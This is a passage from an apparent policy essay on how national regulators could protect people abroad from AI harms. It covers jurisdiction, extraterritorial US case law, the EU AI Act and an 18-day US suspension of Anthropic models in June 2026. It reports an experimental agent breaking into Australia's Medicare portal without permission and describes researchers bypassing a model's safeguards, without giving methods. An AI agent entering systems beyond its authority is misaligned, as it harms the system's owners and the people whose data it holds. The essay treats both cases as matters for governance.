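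The human rights route is also narrower than Druzin and colleagues suggest, at least for the countries with the leading developers. The United States does not allow individuals to complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, though it does allow complaints from other states that accept the same procedure, such as Australia. But the committee could only try to mediate and then publish a report, and governments have hardly ever used such procedures against each other. Foreign victims might instead sue in national courts, which have their own limits on claims from abroad.

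Governments that want a clearer answer could also ask the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on AI from the International Court of Justice, as the Assembly did on climate change in 2023 after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The request would need a majority vote, and the United States could argue against it but not veto it. The opinion would not bind an American regulator, but judges in countries such as Germany could use it when deciding what their own regulators must do.

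## How far can a national regulator act across borders?

A regulator may have a duty to protect people abroad but no power over whoever endangers them. It usually has power over developers in its own country, because local inspectors and judges can reach their staff, servers and bank accounts, no matter where the victims live. A country has much more difficulty protecting its own people from a foreign developer.

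### Making rules, judging and enforcing

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over people, companies and events. International lawyers divide it into three powers:

- **Prescriptive jurisdiction** is the power to make rules, such as a law requiring developers to monitor their training runs.
- **Adjudicative jurisdiction** is the power of a country's courts to decide a case, which usually requires some link between the defendant and the country.
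- **Enforcement jurisdiction** is the power to make people comply by searching offices, seizing money or switching off servers.

A state needs an accepted ground for making a rule. The usual one is territory, which covers what people do inside the country and acts that begin abroad and finish at home, such as a shot fired across a border. Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies anywhere. The effects principle covers conduct that takes place entirely abroad but does substantial harm at home. American courts developed it in the 1940s against foreign cartels, and other governments resisted it for decades before many adopted versions of it. States also claim power over serious threats to their security and over a few crimes, such as piracy, that any country may punish.

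Enforcement has much tighter limits. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission. Australia could pass a law on how companies in San Francisco train AI agents, citing the effects in Australia, but its inspectors couldn't enter OpenAI's offices to enforce it.

So a regulator that reaches outward to protect its own residents is in a different position from one that controls its own developers to protect people abroad:

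| What the regulator wants | Ground for the rule | Can it enforce the rule alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia wants to keep an unsafe American model off its market | Territory | Mostly, through local sales, app stores and network blocks |
| Australia wants to change how an American company trains its agents | Effects | Only if the company has Australian assets or customers that it wants to keep |
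| The United States wants to change how the same company trains its agents, to protect Australians | Territory and nationality | Yes |

In the last row, only the harm is abroad. The company, its engineers and the training run are all in the United States, so the regulator can inspect, fine or stop the company without acting abroad.

The regulator would still need some help from other countries. Evidence of the damage would be on Australian servers, and American investigators would need Australia's consent to examine them there. If an American developer trained a model in a data centre abroad, the United States could regulate that work on the basis of the company's nationality, but its inspectors would need the host country's cooperation to inspect the building.

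### Where American law stops

American judges apply an extra test to federal statutes. They presume that Congress legislates for the United States, so a statute has no effect abroad unless its text clearly gives it one. The Supreme Court set out the method in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016):

1. Does the statute clearly say that it applies abroad? If so, it does, within whatever limits Congress set.
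2. If not, what is the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the people and interests it protects? If the conduct relevant to that focus happened in the United States, the case is a domestic one, even if other events took place abroad.

Supervising American developers may not be enough for a regulator to pass the second step, as *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) shows. Australian investors lost money on the bank's shares, which they had bought in Australia. They said the fraud had begun in Florida, where a mortgage company owned by the bank had allegedly inflated its own value. The court held that the statute was about buying and selling shares, which these investors had done in Australia, so the alleged deceit in Florida didn't help them. Within a month Congress gave courts power to hear cases brought by the government, but not by private investors, when significant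 steps in a fraud took place in the United States.

*Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) concerned an American maker of remote controls for cranes, which had won about $96 million from foreign companies that used its brand, mostly on goods they sold in Europe. The court overturned the award. It held that the maker could recover only for unlawful use of the brand in the United States, even if use abroad confused American buyers.

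*Abitron* makes it harder for an American agency to use a vague statute against conduct in another country, even if that conduct harms Americans. It is much less of an obstacle for an agency that supervises OpenAI or Anthropic at home. If a law said "no developer may train an agent on the live internet without monitoring it", the forbidden conduct would be the training. An unmonitored run in California would be a domestic violation whether the agent broke into a website in Ohio or in Canberra.

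The law's wording still matters. If it instead forbade "injuring the public through AI", a developer could argue, as the bank did, that the law's focus was the injury, which happened in Australia. Drafters can avoid the dispute by defining the offence as something the developer does or fails to do. They should deal with compensation separately. In *RJR Nabisco* the court accepted that part of the racketeering statute applied to some crimes abroad, but it threw out the European governments' claim because private plaintiffs had to show an injury in the United States. Two years later, in *WesternGeco v. ION*, the court let an American patent owner recover profits lost abroad because the wrongful act was exporting parts from the United States.

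### How Europe and South Korea bind foreign developers

Most countries have no frontier developer to supervise, so they regulate foreign ones through access to their markets. Under the EU's AI Act, a foreign company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union must generally appoint a representative there, who keeps its technical documents and answers the regulator. The European Commission may demand information, evaluate the model, and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. It may also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

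South Korea requires foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative if they pass a trillion won in total annual revenue, 10 billion won in AI service revenue, or a million daily users in the country. The maximum fine for not appointing one is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. A company that large could easily ignore the fine, though it might worry more about losing the government's goodwill.

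The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, so there is a longer history of enforcement under EU privacy law, which is also meant to apply to companies abroad. In September 2024 the Dutch privacy authority fined Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million for building a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. American courts generally refuse to collect other countries' fines, so the authority had almost nothing to seize. It said it was examining whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

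Governments have done better against companies that wanted to keep their customers. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. In February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea after the privacy regulator raised concerns. It resumed them in April after revising its policies.

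However, blocking a product doesn't undo its release. Koreans who already had the DeepSeek app could still use it, and anyone could download the company's models and run them elsewhere. Market rules are also less effective against a model that its developer never sells. Even if Australia had banned every OpenAI product in June 2026, the experimental agent could still have reached the Medicare portal.

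### Pooling market access

A threat to close one small market may not change how a developer builds its models. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year in each of ten countries, and a safeguard would cost it $600 million a year. If one country made the safeguard a condition of entry, the developer would lose less by leaving that country than by paying for the safeguard. If all ten did so together, leaving would lose it $1 billion a year, so it would pay for the safeguard.

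Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose this kind of alliance. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their article, which names India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible participants. These countries would admit only companies that accepted pre-release testing and independent audits. They would also share laboratories and a system for reporting incidents, and agree on a safety agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

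The condition could cover training as well as products. A member could refuse to admit ChatGPT unless auditors had confirmed that OpenAI monitored its unreleased agents, even though the member had no power to inspect the company. This is probably the best hope for a country such as Australia if the American government doesn't act.

The alliance would be hard to hold together. In the example, it fails if five of the ten countries drop out, since the developer would then lose only $500 million by leaving. Each country also has a reason to stay out, because outsiders get the safer model without risking anything if the others succeed and the developer sells one version everywhere. A threat to close the market is also credible only if a country could do without the model.

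Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries rather than companies. An international organisation would check whether each government properly regulated the AI developers on its territory. Members would refuse imports with AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chains, and could also stop selling that country the chips and other inputs that developers need.

Aviation regulators already act across borders to some extent. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to international standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but couldn't add new ones, however safe an individual airline was. Mexico regained its rating in September 2023.

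Certifying countries suits the Medicare problem, because a government that ignored training runs could fail certification even if every product on sale was safe. But it would also penalise a careful developer for its government's neglect. Aviation is also an easier case because the United States could do without extra Mexican flights, whereas a boycott of American AI would deprive most members of the best models available. Trager and colleagues' scheme therefore depends heavily on whether the United States joins it.

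### Eighteen days in June 2026

The source state can do in an afternoon what might take an alliance of importers years. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, about 50 organisations according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. The partners used it to search for software flaws so they could fix them before attackers found them.

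Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary, and a scramble of about 24 hours followed. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick requiring it to get a government licence before providing either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) noted that this included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

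#### The stated reasons

In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a republished Bloomberg report. The reasons came out later, and the two sides disagreed about them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version of events, as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain something that worked as a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that export controls were the last resort after Anthropic refused.

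Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, and that the method had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

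Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and most of the evidence remains private. But its claim about weaker models is specific, and other researchers could check it. If the claim is right, the suspension prevented very little harm, because attackers could have used those models instead.

#### The legal basis

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it license exports of sensitive civilian technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the steps:

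1. Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence immediately and without public consultation.
2. The letter cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on military intelligence users in a fixed list of countries, including Russia and China.
3. A "deemed export" takes place when somebody in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreigner, even if nothing crosses the border.
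4. On the government's apparent theory, Anthropic released its model to foreigners by letting them use it.

The fourth step is the weakest. A user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce had itself treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers. The same essay objects that programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't count sharing the program as a deemed export.

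The second step is also strained, because a regulation about the intelligence services of a short list of countries is an odd basis for cutting off Canadians. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it.

No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

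#### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, and that Lutnick could change the list at any time. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos for its international partners.

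#### Did anyone count foreign users?

Foreign users lost access to the same models as Americans, but they had no vote in the country that cut off access. Axios reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of America's allies. The European Commission said such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Some of the European researchers quoted in the article wanted Europe to build its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete and should instead secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible trade threats.

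Nothing published shows that Commerce weighed the danger to people abroad or their loss of access. The powers it cited concern America's security, and its June 26 letter refers to "diversion risks", the chance that the technology would reach people who shouldn't have it. On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick questions about his authority, evidence and procedure. Their *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) mentions American competitiveness and national security, but none of its 12 questions is about users abroad.

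From 26 June, the exception for foreign employees let a Canadian engineer at an approved American company use Mythos, but a Canadian hospital that wanted to find flaws in its own systems could not. This, too, is easier to explain if officials were considering only whom they could trust and which Americans needed the model than if they were also trying to protect hospitals abroad.

Whether the shutdown helped foreigners depends on disputed facts. If Fable gave attackers a serious new capability, the shutdown protected people everywhere, and a regulator that counted foreigners equally might have ordered it too. If Anthropic's account is right, foreigners lost a useful model for more than two weeks and gained almost nothing. Either way, a regulator trying to protect them would have had little need for a rule based on nationality. It would have told Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone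 until it fixed the fault. Such an order covers an American company's conduct at home and doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as an export. In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should have this power under a transparent and fair process set by statute.

### Can foreign victims sue?

If the regulator doesn't act, foreign victims may sue in the company's home country, where the courts usually have jurisdiction over it. American judges may still dismiss the case if another country's courts are more convenient, and they give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of court than to an American's. After a gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 killed thousands of people, a federal court in New York dismissed the victims' claims against Union Carbide, the American parent company, in favour of India's courts. The company settled there in 1989 for $470 million.

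British courts have been more open to some foreign claimants. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let about 1,800 Zambian villagers sue a British mining company in England over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The judges thought Zambia was the natural place for the trial, but they allowed the case to proceed in England because the villagers might not have found lawyers and funding in Zambia.

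The next difficulty is that criminals often do the immediate damage. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government sued American gun companies, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to drug cartel traffickers. A federal statute shields gun companies from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, so Mexico had to show that the companies had broken the law themselves. It argued that they had aided the dealers' illegal sales. The Supreme Court unanimously held that knowing some dealers broke the law and failing to stop them didn't amount to aiding them. It rejected the claim because Mexico hadn't plausibly shown that the companies took part in the illegal sales or wanted them to succeed.

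Mexico lost for reasons other than being foreign, and the gun statute doesn't cover AI. Patients hurt in a cyberattack on a hospital in southern Africa could accuse an American AI developer of ordinary negligence without claiming that it aided the hackers. They would still need to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and that the criminals' decision to attack didn't break the causal link between its carelessness and their injuries. If they did claim that the developer had aided the attack, the ruling against Mexico would be a serious obstacle, since most developers try to stop hackers from using their models.

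The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain violations of international law. In *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement allege that Cisco, a California company, designed a surveillance system that helped Chinese officials find, detain and torture them. A federal appeals court allowed the main claims to go ahead in 2023, partly because Cisco had done much of the work in California. In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether victims can use the statute against a company that aided the abuse but didn't commit it. If they can't, the statute would apply to few technology suppliers, because suppliers seldom commit such abuse themselves.

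Even under the appeals court's reading, the statute would help few victims of AI. It covers only violations that nearly all countries recognise and define precisely, such as torture and genocide. A developer that knowingly built a system for a secret police force might be liable, but one that failed to monitor an AI agent would not.

A claim over the Medicare intrusion would fit better under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The Act covers some computers outside the United States, and it lets governments as well as individuals sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000. Services Australia would have to show that OpenAI intentionally entered the portal without permission, but OpenAI's engineers didn't know about the break-in until weeks later. American courts have barely begun to consider whether a developer "intends" what its agent does on its own.

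### Conflicting rules and retaliation

Critics of extraterritorial laws warn that other governments will copy them or retaliate. US export controls are an example of such laws, because some apply to goods that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can need an American licence if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the US government used this rule to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC complied because it couldn't make advanced chips without American tools.

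In November 2026 the United States extended its export controls on chips to cover how the chips are used. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, announced the rule on 15 November and said it would stop companies from getting around existing limits by renting computing power in third countries (BIS 2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs a licence if its chips provide more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips to companies with headquarters or parents in China and certain other countries. The rule applies even to chips already installed, so a Malaysian company might need US permission to take on a new customer in Malaysia.

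WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules. However, the same rule gave up a claim to foreign-made AI. It removed a January 2025 control on model weights and a related foreign direct product rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

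China has copied the American method. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some goods made abroad if at least 0.1% of their value came from Chinese rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers depend on. It suspended the rule the next month as part of a trade truce with the United States. The EU has taken a different approach since 1996, when it prohibited European companies from obeying certain American sanctions on Cuba, Libya and Iran. A company operating in both the EU and the United States could then break European law by following the sanctions or American law by ignoring them.

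AI rules could put developers in the same position. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, including by accessing them directly. Lutnick's letter prohibited Anthropic from giving any foreign person access to Fable or Mythos without a licence. If the Commission had demanded access for European evaluators during those 18 days and Commerce had refused a licence, Anthropic would have had to disobey one of them. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the model's release, would also have needed American permission to test them again.

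Most differences between safety rules are less serious. If one country requires incident reports within 72 hours and another within 15 days, a developer can obey both by reporting within 72 hours. Political retaliation is a bigger danger for countries that regulate foreign developers. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A pooled market would be an obvious target for the same threat, and its smaller members would find it hardest to resist.

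These objections are weak when a source state regulates its own developers to protect people abroad. Foreign governments are unlikely to retaliate because an American agency made OpenAI monitor its agents or report a break-in to the victim. They are more likely to object when a source state withholds a model that their people want, as the United States did in June. The source state could limit the damage by explaining the danger to its allies and letting their evaluators check the evidence.

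## What would a globally oriented mandate require in practice?

A source state that wanted its AI regulator to protect people abroad would have to put that aim in the regulator's statute. Officials would also need ways to estimate foreign losses, hear from the people at risk, warn them of danger and compensate them if prevention failed. No country has built all of this for AI, but governments have tried each part in other fields.

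### Purpose clauses that name people abroad

One of the best-known examples of such a mandate is the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, which sets seven goals for Welsh public bodies, including "a globally responsible Wales". The Act defines this as a nation that, when it does anything to improve its own well-being, considers whether doing so "may make a positive contribution to global well-being".

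The definition mentions possible benefits but not harm. An AI regulator with the same goal could approve a model after noting that it might help doctors abroad, without considering whether criminals could use it against foreign hospitals. The Act also places a stronger duty on public bodies to maximise their contribution to all seven goals, but they can decide how to balance the global goal against the six that concern Wales itself.

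It is hard to find a decision that the global goal changed. The most famous decision associated with the Act is the Welsh government's refusal in 2019 to build a relief road for the M4 motorway. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) quotes the first minister, who attached "very significant weight" to the damage the road would do to the Gwent Levels. These are protected wetlands in Wales, so the decision is weak evidence of how officials treat harm abroad.

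Monmouthshire County Council's measure against deforestation is a better candidate. A campaigner quoted by Wales 247 praised the council for showing how Wales could be "a globally responsible nation". But pupils had lobbied for the measure, and a supporter's praise doesn't show that the council would have acted differently without the Act.

Campaigners have tried to tie the goal to more specific duties. *Working Towards a globally responsible Wales* (Institute of Welsh Affairs, 2023) reports that ministers drafting a law on public purchasing refused to state global responsibility more clearly in the text but promised to cover it in statutory guidance. The Welsh government has since told Nation.Cymru that the law's new duties, due to come fully into force in early 2026, would require public bodies to act on their well-being objectives, including global responsibility. Assessing a supplier's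 environmental and social risks before signing a contract is a much clearer task for a buyer than considering the well-being of the world.

The Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, reviewed the whole Act after ten years. Its report, *Fit for the Future?* (2026), cites several witnesses, including a former Future Generations Commissioner, who found it difficult to prove that any decision resulted from the Act. The Auditor General had found that some public bodies gave the Act "little or no explicit consideration". The commissioner can advise and review but can't force a body to change its mind, and one academic pointed out that the office had £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. The committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges.

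The global goal seems to have the same problems. *A globally responsible Wales*, by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, finds that public bodies don't clearly and credibly explain what they contribute to the world. The Wales Overseas Agencies Group, which represents international charities, worries that the drive for foreign investment may lead the government to overlook investors' records on human rights and the environment. A country trying to attract AI developers would face a similar temptation.

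The European Union has a broader and older clause. Article 208 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to "take account of the objectives of development cooperation" in any policy likely to affect developing countries. The chief objective is to reduce and eventually end poverty. EU officials call this principle policy coherence for development, and they take it to include limiting the harm that European policies do abroad. Article 208 covers the southern African hospital patients much better than the Welsh goal would. But Australia isn't a developing country, so a clause copied from Article 208 would not have covered the Medicare intrusion.

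The best evidence that Article 208 changed a decision comes from farming. For decades the EU paid exporters to sell surplus food abroad, which undercut farmers in poor countries. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the EU Policy Coherence for Development* (2019) notes that a 2010 policy paper on farm reform recognised the coherence commitment, and that the 2013 reform ended the systematic use of these subsidies. The commitment may have helped, but members of the World Trade Organization had already agreed in 2005 to aim to end such subsidies by 2013, so the EU had another strong reason to drop them.

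In routine decisions, Article 208 had less visible influence. From 2009, the Commission instructed officials in its guidelines to assess effects on developing countries when preparing new policies, but only a limited number of assessments between 2009 and 2016 even mentioned those effects. Staff in different departments had no common understanding of the principle. The Commission also tried to screen its annual work programme for relevant policies, but it had no precise guidelines for identifying them, and the departments never took responsibility for the screening.

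An AI statute could avoid some of these problems by specifying which harms and decisions it covers. For example, it could require the regulator to assess the risk of death, serious injury and serious damage to people in any country before approving a model or a training run. It could also require the regulator to give written reasons whenever it accepts a risk abroad that it would refuse at home. A court or auditor could check whether the regulator had met both requirements.

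### A separate account of foreign effects

The simplest way for the regulator to assess foreign effects would be to list them separately from domestic ones. The 2003 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising policies, told officials to identify and quantify effects on people outside Britain separately where this was reasonable and the effects might change the conclusion. But it also said that a proposal should generally not go ahead if it would leave Britain worse off, even if it brought a net benefit overall. Officials could therefore publish a large foreign benefit and still give it no weight when deciding whether to go ahead with a proposal that would leave Britain worse off.

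So the regulator would need a second step, in which somebody chooses the foreign weight, *w*. A minister or the legislature is better placed than an economist to choose it, since the choice is mainly moral and political. Keeping the two steps apart also means that if a new government's minister lowered *w* from 0.5 to 0.1, officials could apply the new weight to the existing estimates.

#### What is a foreign life worth?

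Before officials can apply a weight, they have to decide how to value deaths abroad. The legal scholars Arden Rowell and Lesley Wexler showed in *Valuing Foreign Lives* (2014) that American policy had no consistent way of doing so.

One method adjusts the American value of a statistical life for income:

value abroad = American value × (income abroad ÷ American income)^*η*

The exponent *η* sets how quickly the value of a life falls as income falls. If *η* is 0, every life has the same value. If *η* is 1, the value is proportional to income, so in a country where people earn about one twenty-eighth as much as Americans, the $14.2 million used in the United States becomes $500,000, the lower figure in the hospital example. If *η* is 1.5, the value in that country is about $94,000.

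In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, published a chapter on climate damage that drew on estimates that valued lives according to income. One set put a death in a rich country at $1.5 million and a death in the poorest countries at $100,000. Delegates from developing countries objected strongly, but the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of the social cost of carbon also adjusts the value of deaths abroad for income.

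The case for adjusting the American value is strongest when the people at risk pay for their own protection. If a poor country's government spent the American value of $14 million to prevent each expected death from AI, it would have less for vaccines and clean water, which can save many more lives for the same money. Using that value would push the government into a choice its people wouldn't make.

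But the argument doesn't apply when a source state makes an American developer pay for a safeguard. The patients in southern Africa give up nothing, so what they could afford shouldn't affect how much protection they get. American agencies already accept this point at home, where they don't value deaths in Mississippi less than deaths in Massachusetts. Using the lower value for the southern African patients would amount to giving each of them a weight of about 0.04.

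The adjustment makes more sense for a precaution that burdens the people it protects, such as a delay to a medical model. Even then, officials would have to value the lives of patients who die waiting the same way as the lives the delay saves. Publishing the number of expected deaths before converting them into money would let readers see how much the conversion affected the result.

#### Who is exposed?

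A regulator may have no reliable estimate of deaths abroad. To estimate the damage from a cyberattack on foreign hospitals, it would need to know which software they run, how quickly they install updates and whether they could treat patients without computers. Few governments publish this about their own hospitals, and those with the fewest security staff probably know the least. Officials may then describe the harm as unquantified and leave it out of the total.

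Developers hold some of the missing information. They can usually estimate how many customers they have in each country, and their logs can show which outside computers an agent has contacted, as OpenAI's eventually did. A statute could require developers to give the regulator this information before a release and after an incident. The requirement wouldn't help much with a downloadable model, because its developer can't see who is running it.

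Where the regulator has no better estimate of how harm would be distributed across countries, it could use a default. For a pathogen that spreads everywhere, it could allocate expected deaths in proportion to population, which would put about 96% of them outside the United States. For a cyberattack, the number of internet users or hospital beds might be a better guide. These estimates would be crude, but for most countries they would be more accurate than assuming no harm.

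### Consultation before a decision

The Espoo Convention of 1991 is the most developed scheme for consulting people across a border. It covers projects such as power stations, refineries and large dams. If a project might do significant harm in another country, the source state must notify that country no later than it informs its own public. People in both countries must get the same opportunity to comment. The two governments then discuss ways to reduce the harm. The source state must take due account of the comments and send the other country its final decision with reasons.

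A source state can avoid the procedure by judging that significant harm to other countries is unlikely. Britain did this in 2013, when it approved the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station without notifying countries such as Germany and Ireland. In 2016 the convention's compliance committee found that Britain should have notified the countries an accident might affect. Britain then asked other countries whether they wanted to be consulted, but construction continued.

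An AI regulator could make the same judgement about almost any model, since the worst outcomes are usually unlikely. The statute would therefore have to define when consultation is compulsory, for instance when a developer's own tests show that a model could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. Consulting nearly 200 governments one by one would take too long, so a standing panel of foreign regulators, with a month to reply and some funding for poorer members, would be more realistic. The United States signed the Espoo Convention but never ratified it, so any duty to consult would have to come from new American law.

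Requiring other countries' consent goes further than consulting them. Under the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, which covers hazardous chemicals and pesticides, once the members agree to list a chemical, each of them states whether it will accept imports. Exporting members must make their companies comply with these decisions. A country that refuses imports must also stop making the chemical for its own use, so it can't use the scheme to protect a local producer.

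The convention's main weakness is that members have tried to decide by consensus, so a few can block a listing. Its expert committee has repeatedly recommended adding chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer, but countries that mine or use it have kept it off the list since 2006.

This kind of consent would work for the medical model if its developer sold it country by country, but not for a model that anyone can download. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was not exported, and the only consent that would have mattered was permission to use the server.

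### Early warning

When something has gone wrong, speed matters more than discussion. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, by which time a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification, which requires a state that has a nuclear accident to tell any country that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined during the Cold War.

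The convention relies on the source state to admit that an accident has happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The levels in Europe were harmless, and the convention covers only releases that could matter for safety in another country, so Russia may have had no duty to report. Still, the affected countries had to work out for themselves what had happened.

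AI incidents are harder for outsiders to detect than radiation, and the source state may not know about them either. A treaty that bound only governments wouldn't have helped Services Australia in June 2026, because the American government apparently had no information to pass on. Reporting has to start with the developer, who must also be required to warn the victim directly instead of waiting for two governments to exchange messages.

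*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, suggests what such a duty might cover. It proposes a reporting window of about 72 hours for incidents including stolen model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards and behaviour outside intended limits. The last category would have covered the Medicare intrusion, which fell below the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. It might also cover thousands of trivial cases, so a regulator would probably want to limit it to behaviour that affects somebody outside the company.

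The same article argues that rival powers worry about a similar short list of dangers and could agree on narrow measures against them. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, reaches a similar conclusion from surveys and interviews with experts. It found that near-term cooperation is most feasible on incident reporting, shared categories of risk and training for countries with less expertise, partly because none of these requires governments to share sensitive details. The experts trusted private companies less than any other group they rated, which is another reason to make reporting compulsory.

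National AI institutes are an obvious channel for these reports. Several of them formed an international network in November 2024 and have tested models together. But by 2026 the network still didn't appear to require members to tell one another about incidents, and Australia's AI Safety Institute had to learn of the Medicare intrusion from its own government.

Institutes could also exchange assurances about developers before anything goes wrong. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, summarise an expert workshop on a bill that Britain was then preparing. They recommend that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible and keep its own power to act in an emergency. They also propose that the bill cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful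 effects" on the United Kingdom. A source state could adopt the same wording for harm in any country, so that its regulator's assurances would cover risks to foreigners. Workshop participants recognised that no single state can create a system of mutual assurances, but a state can start giving assurances without waiting for others.

### Compensation across borders

Prevention and warnings will sometimes fail, so Tran looks for models of compensation in other dangerous or international activities, starting with vaccines. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the international vaccine programme COVAX set up a compensation scheme for people in poorer countries who suffered serious side effects. Claimants didn't have to prove fault, and the scheme operated even in conflict zones and countries with weak courts. A small charge on each dose helped pay for it.

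Under a no-fault scheme, people harmed by an AI system would not have to explain in court why it behaved as it did, which even its developer may not fully understand. Tran mainly worries about who pays. Governments had good reason to back vaccines, which protect everyone, but AI companies mostly work for profit. If taxpayers covered the damage, companies would keep their gains without bearing the losses, and might take more risks as a result. Tran finds few scholars who support fully state-funded schemes, except where governments are closely involved in the risky activity or benefit directly from it.

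Nuclear power offers a way to divide the bill. Under the Paris Convention and the agreement that supplements it, Tran describes three layers of cover for an accident:

1. The plant's operator carries insurance of at least €700 million and is liable even if it did nothing wrong.
2. The country where the plant stands provides at least another €500 million.
3. The member states together provide at least €300 million more.

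Victims claim against the operator and don't have to work out which supplier or engineer made the mistake. The operator is usually liable even if terrorists caused the harm. Updated rules allow up to 30 years to claim for personal injuries that appear slowly.

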